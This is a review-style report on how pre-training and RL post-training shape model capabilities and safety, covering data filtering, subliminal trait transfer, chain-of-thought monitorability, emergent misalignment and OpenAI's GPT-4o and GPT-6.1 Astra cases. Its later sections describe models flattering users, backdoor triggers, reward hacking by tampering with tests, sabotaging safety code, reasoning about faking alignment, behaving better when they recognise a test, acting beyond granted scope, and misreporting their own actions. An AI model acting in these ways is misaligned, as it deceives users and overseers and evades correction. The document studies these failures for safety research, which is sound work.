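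The study by Du and colleagues is good evidence that short RL runs mostly elicit abilities the base model already has. It leaves open whether the base could also have solved what the longer training added, because the two results come from different models and the 29 problems came from an easy test.

### Evidence for new abilities

The opposing case began with experiments in which RL achieved more than repeated sampling. The best known, ProRL (2025), reported that prolonged RL enabled a model to solve problems that its base model had failed despite extensive sampling. If so, Yue and colleagues may have tested models with too little RL training.

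Another 2025 experiment, by Yuan and colleagues, suggests how this could happen. They taught a model two functions, f and g, but never showed it the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught it to combine them, and it could apply the skill in new settings. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) uses results like this to reconcile the two sides, concluding that RL can extend a model's range if the model learned the basic skills in earlier training. In the synthetic tasks it covers, RL generalised well after fine-tuning on individual skills but poorly after fine-tuning on complete solutions.

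One objection is that a large pre-trained model may already have seen similar combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ruled this out by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language has 20 letters and fixed rules for replacing short strings with single letters. If the rules are ae → c and bc → a, the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pre-training consisted of single steps like these, in both directions. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

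The answer also had to fit within 256 tokens. The problems had five levels of difficulty. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits at the first level, is one step too long at the second and is two steps too long at the third. The fourth and fifth levels are harder than anything in the RL training. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 62.5% of the problems at the first level, 18.75% at the second, 6.25% at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After RL, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

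It did so by learning shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. Each shortcut can be checked against the rules. The RL model's use of valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and they outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. The model also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, so it didn't have to find a new one by chance each time.

The researchers compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step too. RL also trains the model on failed answers. If a kind of step is more common in failed answers to a problem than in successful ones, RL makes it less probable.

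Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it only to remove one gate at a time. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when the step-by-step solution fitted within the limit, but rarely solved those needing longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly used a shortcut that it had never been shown and that the RL problems had never required.

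This is the strongest evidence that RL can do more than repeat solutions the starting model already samples. But the token limit creates much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. RL taught it a new, shorter method for something it could already partly do, which may not be a new kind of ability.

The shortcuts also never reliably appeared when the pre-training data contained few runs of consecutive reductions. Adding more reductions without putting them in sequence did not help.

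Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that RL produced no new methods. They taught versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols by working forwards from the starting value, backwards from the result, or both ways. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting value. After RL on longer problems, models taught only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards), and none developed the other method. Models taught both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which to use.

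However, these runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts in the artificial language took several thousand iterations to appear. The two set-ups are too different to compare directly, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see a new method.

### How far the evidence goes

RL clearly brings out abilities the model already has, and in short runs on small models this seems to account for most of the gain. It can also teach a model to combine known skills into methods that the starting model practically never uses. None of these experiments shows RL teaching a skill or fact for which the model had no foundation, and it is hard to see how rewarding the final answer could do that.

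Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt. No number of failures can prove that the rate is zero, so defenders of the sharpening view can always say that the solution was there but rare. And a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has the ability in a useful sense only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but someone who wants medical advice can't, so for them the model becomes useful only once RL has made correct answers common.

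The distinction matters even less in long tasks, where gains at each step compound. If a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row and RL raises the success rate per decision from 50% to 95%, the chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 36%. RL has only made the model more reliable at decisions the base model already got right half the time, but the result looks like a new ability.

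Evidence is also scarcest for long tasks. Nearly all the experiments above test single responses to self-contained problems with checkable answers, whereas developers now train models to work with tools over hundreds of steps. An agent can learn from error messages and search results that sampling from the base model alone would not produce. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may be one reason RL added so little in their tests.

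The scale of these experiments is another reason for caution. Apart from the much smaller model trained on the artificial language, the models have between about 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most had far less RL than commercial models get. A larger base model may have more skills for RL to combine into new abilities. It may also already solve more problems occasionally, which would give RL more existing abilities to elicit. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is greater.

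### Predicting a post-trained model from its base

If RL only makes correct answers the base model can already produce more likely, the base model's pass@k at a large k (the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts) is a ceiling on what its RL-trained version can do in one attempt. A developer could sample each problem 1,000 times before post-training and know roughly the best possible result. If RL can also combine skills, the trained model could exceed that ceiling, and the developer would need to test the component skills separately.

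Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to measure both. The task used two operations on a string of five digits: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave small models different amounts of practice with the single operations and with combinations of them, then gave every model the same RL on combinations:

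| Model | Training before RL | Pass@1 / pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 / pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0% / 0% | 47.6% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% / 18.0% | 45.2% / 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% / 89.3% | 98.8% / 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% / 3.3% | 17.2% / 37.6% |

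The first two rows show why a score of zero is hard to interpret. Both models had mastered the single operations, and neither solved any test problem in 64 attempts, but only Gemma improved during RL. According to its training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

A ceiling estimated from the third row would have been far too low. Qwen's pass@64 was 18% before RL, but after RL it solved 45% of problems in one attempt. A ceiling might still exist at a much larger k, but measuring it could take millions of samples, which would make it little use for planning.

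Testing the component skills worked poorly for the model in the last row, which could not perform G by itself but used G correctly inside some complete solutions and improved with RL. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that adding component tests to pass@k improves its predictions. For real tasks, researchers would also have to decide what the component skills are, which is much harder than in a task with two known operations.

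Ordinary accuracy before RL can be an even worse guide to performance after it. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning sometimes did worse after RL, while pass@k at a large k and loss on held-out examples were better predictors. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more accurate but less varied, which leaves RL with fewer different attempts to select from. Qu also cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which applying RL directly to partly pre-trained models improved pass@k even at high k, whereas fine-tuning followed by RL tended only to sharpen what the models could already do. Two models with the same base can therefore respond differently to the same RL.

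For now, pass@k is more useful for showing that RL could strengthen an ability than for ruling that ability out. If a base model solves a problem even occasionally, RL can probably make it do so much more often. If it fails every time, longer training may still teach it to solve the problem, particularly if it has most of the necessary skills. This also weakens any safety result that relies on an older release having failed a test. Even a reliable limit on what RL can teach would not apply to distillation from a stronger model or mid-training on new data, which developers commonly use on the same base.

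## Which safety-relevant properties are set in pre-training?

Most of a model's dangerous knowledge comes from pre-training and is hard to remove afterwards. Pre-training also affects how a model tends to behave, how much it can work out without writing down its reasoning, and which traits it picks up from another model's output. Post-training can change these properties more easily than it can remove dangerous knowledge, though researchers disagree about how deep the changes go.

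### Dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model from learning facts about pathogens by removing text about them before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to bioweapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main corpus. In a milder version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and restored those it classified as harmless.

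O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test just by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their scores on general tests did not noticeably fall.

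More importantly, the missing knowledge was hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text from the filtered field, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The best of these was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same articles did not restore any knowledge to the filtered models.

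This resistance is large only by comparison. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A filtered model with web access may therefore be nearly as informative as an unfiltered one about anything easy to find online, although a person could also find it without the model.

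*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for why the filtered models relearned slowly. It describes a way to rewrite some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs. After this change, the unfiltered model recovered more slowly under attack than the strictly filtered one. Slow relearning can therefore depend on how a model's weights are arranged as well as on what it never learned. The result covers only those runs and that amount of fine-tuning, and it gives no reason to think the filtered models contained the missing facts. But it does mean that resistance to one fine-tuning recipe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

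Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pre-training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, without a significant drop on general tests. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

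Their experiment also shows that good filters are hard to build. Of their classifiers, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful text generated with other prompts. When they added it as a second stage of the real filter, the trained model's score on weapons questions went up slightly. The generated documents were probably too unlike real web pages to be a good test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also notes that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good data.

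Two newer methods change the training process instead of only the corpus. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the target knowledge, which makes the knowledge harder to add later. Its experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in and models of up to about a billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, which adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive field. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology group, which the developer can later delete or keep for trusted users. GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic measured only next-token prediction and has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

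Outsiders rarely know what AI companies leave out of their pre-training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its 2025 open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. A new pre-train could use a better filter than the old base, a worse one or none, so the new model could have more or less dangerous knowledge than the old one, regardless of how its general ability changes.

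Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without specialised knowledge. It may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

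### How the corpus portrays AI

When a prompt describes a base model as an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do. Those predictions draw on text about AI in the training data, including news, research papers and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that such text could make models behave worse, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

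Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One had an ordinary corpus and one had a corpus with most AI-related text removed. The other two had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The test offered two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios, such as designing a successor model that is loyal either to its developers or to the current model. For 1,503 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

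| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover. The bad examples raised the rate only slightly, and only in scenarios they matched.

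The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%, a smaller gap than between the base models but still a large one.

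Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to train away. If so, a developer who uses a base model's score to predict how the finished model will behave can get the direction wrong.

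Mid-training an old base model can change its dispositions nearly as much as training a new one, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary model on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the one that had seen such documents throughout training. Bad examples added late in training also caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

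The experiment is a good test of cause and effect, because the models differ only in their data. It is a weaker guide to how a commercial model would act, because choosing between two written options is much easier than doing a long task in which the bad option is tempting, and models of this size can't do such tasks. The researchers trained each model only once, at about 20,000 GPU-hours a run, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. Including good examples throughout pre-training also lowered the average score on seven ability tests by about four points, and scores on two of them fell by 11 points each.

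### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Each token passes through the same number of layers, so a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next one. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. An overseer can read those results in the chain of thought. A stronger base model may be able to do several steps in one pass, and would then need to write fewer intermediate results that an overseer could read.

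Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well models solve mathematics problems when they must answer immediately, without writing out steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had doubled about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure.

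Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more kinds of task and finds slower growth, about half the rate of METR's earlier trend for software tasks in which models could write out their reasoning. Even at the slow end of its estimate, models would reach a time horizon of almost ten minutes without written reasoning by 2030. The paper attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, which is consistent with the long flat stretch in OpenAI's log-perplexity. If the ability to reason without writing depends mainly on the base model, it could have grown faster once OpenAI's base models started to improve again in 2026.

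Another way to study written reasoning is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave open models a puzzle in which they track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one of the model's steps with a wrong arrangement and let it continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave an answer consistent with the altered step only 16% to 18% of the time, largely because they were bad at tracking the boxes. The largest models, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. At 4 billion parameters and above, base and post-trained versions differed by no more than about three percentage points.

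Bigger models depended more on their written steps in this puzzle. But when Xin asked the models to answer without writing anything, accuracy with two swaps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. With four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance. The larger models could do some short problems without written steps, but still needed them for longer ones. A frontier model could probably manage more than two swaps without them, so the number of swaps at which written steps become necessary should rise as base models improve.

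This may explain why earlier work seemed to conflict with Xin's result. She cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. Many of those tasks did not require long chains of steps, so a larger model could have reached the answer without them.

A written chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out something an overseer needs to know. Xin cites another test, MonitorBench, in which more capable models tended to be less monitorable, though monitorability was higher when the deciding facts shaped the intermediate steps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between performance and monitorability. For Qwen3-4B, better performance went with lower monitorability in mathematics and higher in programming. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann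 and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning of several frontier models and reach the same answer from it. The models scored highly on hard problems, but the test covers their ordinary reasoning, not that of a model trying to hide something.

The evidence suggests that monitoring works best on tasks the model can't do without writing out steps, and that a stronger base has fewer such tasks. It doesn't support a simple rule that a stronger base is harder to monitor. Reasoning effort complicates comparisons between bases, because the same model writes fewer steps at a low effort setting. Xin ran the post-trained Qwen3 models with extended thinking turned off, so her results cover differences in size and training but not in effort. To find out what a new base changes, a developer would need to compare it with the old one at matched effort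 and also at matched accuracy.

### Traits passed on by distillation

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything else, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal when it shared a base model with the teacher, but the effect largely disappeared when their base models were different.

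Their explanation is that changing a network so that it favours cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, learning to write those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so it picks up the preference too. In a network with different starting weights, a change that produces the same numbers has no particular connection to favouring cats.

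A shared base turns out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small open models whose training history is known exactly. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how many students favoured the animal more than any control did:

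| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
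| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every case, but it was usually far weaker when the base models differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had declined.

Other work from 2026 mostly agrees that a mismatch weakens the effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo models and concluded that none did in either direction. The two results are compatible because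 a test with less data could miss a small effect.

The effect can extend to abilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and a student model with the same base was then trained on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student did not improve. A Nemotron student's accuracy went from 9.8% to 9.5% after training on the same kind of data.

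In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust even with a shared base. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. They found that transfer depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt but in only 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to prompts still makes it hard to know how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

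A shared base matters less in on-policy distillation, the method behind DeepSeek-V4, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues used this method to transfer a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher with a different base had more effect than one with the student's own base. Much of the signal was fairly visible, because the teacher had raised the probability of words like "bear" even in text unrelated to animals. In a variant of the experiment, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

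A new pre-train therefore gives some protection against traits hidden in data generated by an older model, but only when the transfer depends on matching weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose. Developers who build several releases on one base model and use each to generate training data for the next are in the situation where the number experiments showed the strongest effect.

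### How deep does post-training go?

Post-training shapes most of what users see, and some evidence suggests it can override what a model learned in pre-training. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering the pre-training data did when models were tested with ordinary prompts. Post-training also reduced misaligned choices in the models that initially made the most, and it reversed the apparent harm from adding bad examples throughout pre-training.

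The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the network. There is good evidence for this: fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, while training on 300 million tokens on the same subject did much less to models that had never learned the material. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues in which models tended to return to their pre-training behaviour when trained further, especially larger models with more pre-training data.

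A wrapper may be enough as long as nobody changes the weights. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning them freely, but its own next update also trains the model further. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that training on harmless data could weaken a safeguard, so a developer that reuses a base can't assume the old safeguards will survive new post-training.

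Commercial post-training may nevertheless change these properties more than these experiments suggest. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train each base model and a far smaller share than DeepSeek devoted to V3.2's post-training. They used no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their safety data mostly concerned refusing harmful requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Training the same four base models with extensive reinforcement learning, and with safety training aimed at those risks, would show whether the differences between them last.

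## Can a model become less safe when only its post-training changes?

A model can become less safe when only its post-training changes. Researchers have turned a well-behaved model into one that gives malicious advice by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, and OpenAI has withdrawn one update and cancelled another release because the new version behaved worse than the old one. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers knew which weights they had started from, whereas outsiders have to infer from incomplete statements that OpenAI's base model stayed the same in each case.

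### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

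OpenAI says each of its updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training. It doesn't say the base model was unchanged, and it lists "fresher data" among the April changes, which could mean some mid-training. But it traces the failure to RL, so post-training was probably the cause even if the base model was also trained on some new text.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. RL for a chat model combines several rewards with different weights, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9 (invented numbers). With the primary reward alone, training favours the candid answer. If user ratings make up 40%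 of the total, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever user ratings count for more than a third of the total.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests and hands-on checks by expert staff. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

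Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated results looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. The company now calls this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped cause the problem in training. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on it. The testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative.

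The update also shows that the size of a release is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks only in models that may be at the frontier. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest experimental case also involves GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. They started from the finished model, so the base was certainly the same.

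The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested dangerous activities to a user who was bored. The researchers measured how often this happened on eight questions, and trained several other versions for comparison:

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% |
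| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a security class | About 0% |
| Fine-tuned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, tested without the phrase | Under 0.1% |
| The same version, tested with the phrase | About 50% |

The researchers had picked the eight questions partly because those questions brought out the effect. On a wider set fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6%. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

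The security-class version learned from the same kind of vulnerable code, so the code alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for insecure code. The version with a trigger phrase is a problem for safety testing because a developer who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

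Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. A model can reduce its loss on the insecure code by becoming more like a character who would write it, and who would also give malicious advice on other subjects.

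That doesn't explain why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code and otherwise behave as before. In later experiments, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced the general change, which fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights. If that holds more widely, a developer can't assume that a narrow flaw in its training data will have narrow effects.

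On this account, the harmful behavior comes partly from pre-training. The base model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning can make a malicious one more likely to appear. The same post-training mistake could therefore have different results with different base models.

### When reward hacking spreads

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. A developer would not do that, but might reward bad behaviour by accident, as when a model hacks its reward on a programming task by tampering with the tests.

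In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat in training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They first taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the methods in the prompt. One method is to end a program early with a signal that reports success, so that the tests never run. They then trained the model with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to cheating.

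The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores also got worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, though nobody had trained it on those. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses.

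The version with synthetic documents isn't a pure case of post-training, because training on those documents is a form of mid-training. Comparing the model before and after RL is still valid, because the model already knew how to cheat when RL began, and the broader misbehaviour appeared only once RL had rewarded it for cheating. Commercial training may produce a weaker effect, since the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and made sure the model knew how to exploit them.

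Three measures reduced the broader misalignment in these experiments. The first is to prevent the cheating, for example by repairing the tasks or penalising attempts. The second is to use more varied safety training, including long tasks with tools. The third, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during RL that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

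Inoculation prompting works for much the same reason as the security-class version of the insecure-code experiment. If the instructions allow cheating, a model that cheats is following them, so training is less likely to make it more like a character who breaks rules. A developer who relies on inoculation prompting alone still has a model that has learned to exploit faulty tasks.

Ordinary safety training was less successful. After training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but stayed misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

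### Evaluation awareness

Post-training can also make a model harder to test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model recognised it was being tested in 2% of cases at the start of an experimental RL run and 20.6% by the end. The run was aimed at improving capabilities. This was one run with one set of tests, so it doesn't establish that RL always has this effect, but it shows that evaluation awareness can rise without a new base model and without anyone training for it.

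A model's ability to recognise tests can hide its misbehaviour, even though recognising a test isn't itself misbehaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model deceives users in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of deception is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%. The model would seem to have improved by almost a fifth, although its behaviour with real users hasn't changed.

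The same joint study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, has some evidence that the concern is real. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 mention more often that it might be in a test. It misbehaved less when the researchers added such remarks to its reasoning and more when they removed them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognising the tests, but not all of it can have, since the trained model still did better than the original when its reasoning contained no such remarks.

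The measured rates are best read as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's most recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the company said it would not release the model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. Most of the public information comes from The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the newspaper did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

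Jain described two faults. The first concerned what OpenAI calls scope authorization. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Second, the model gave less reliable accounts of what it had and had not done. The press reports give no rates for either fault, so it's hard to judge how far the model fell short.

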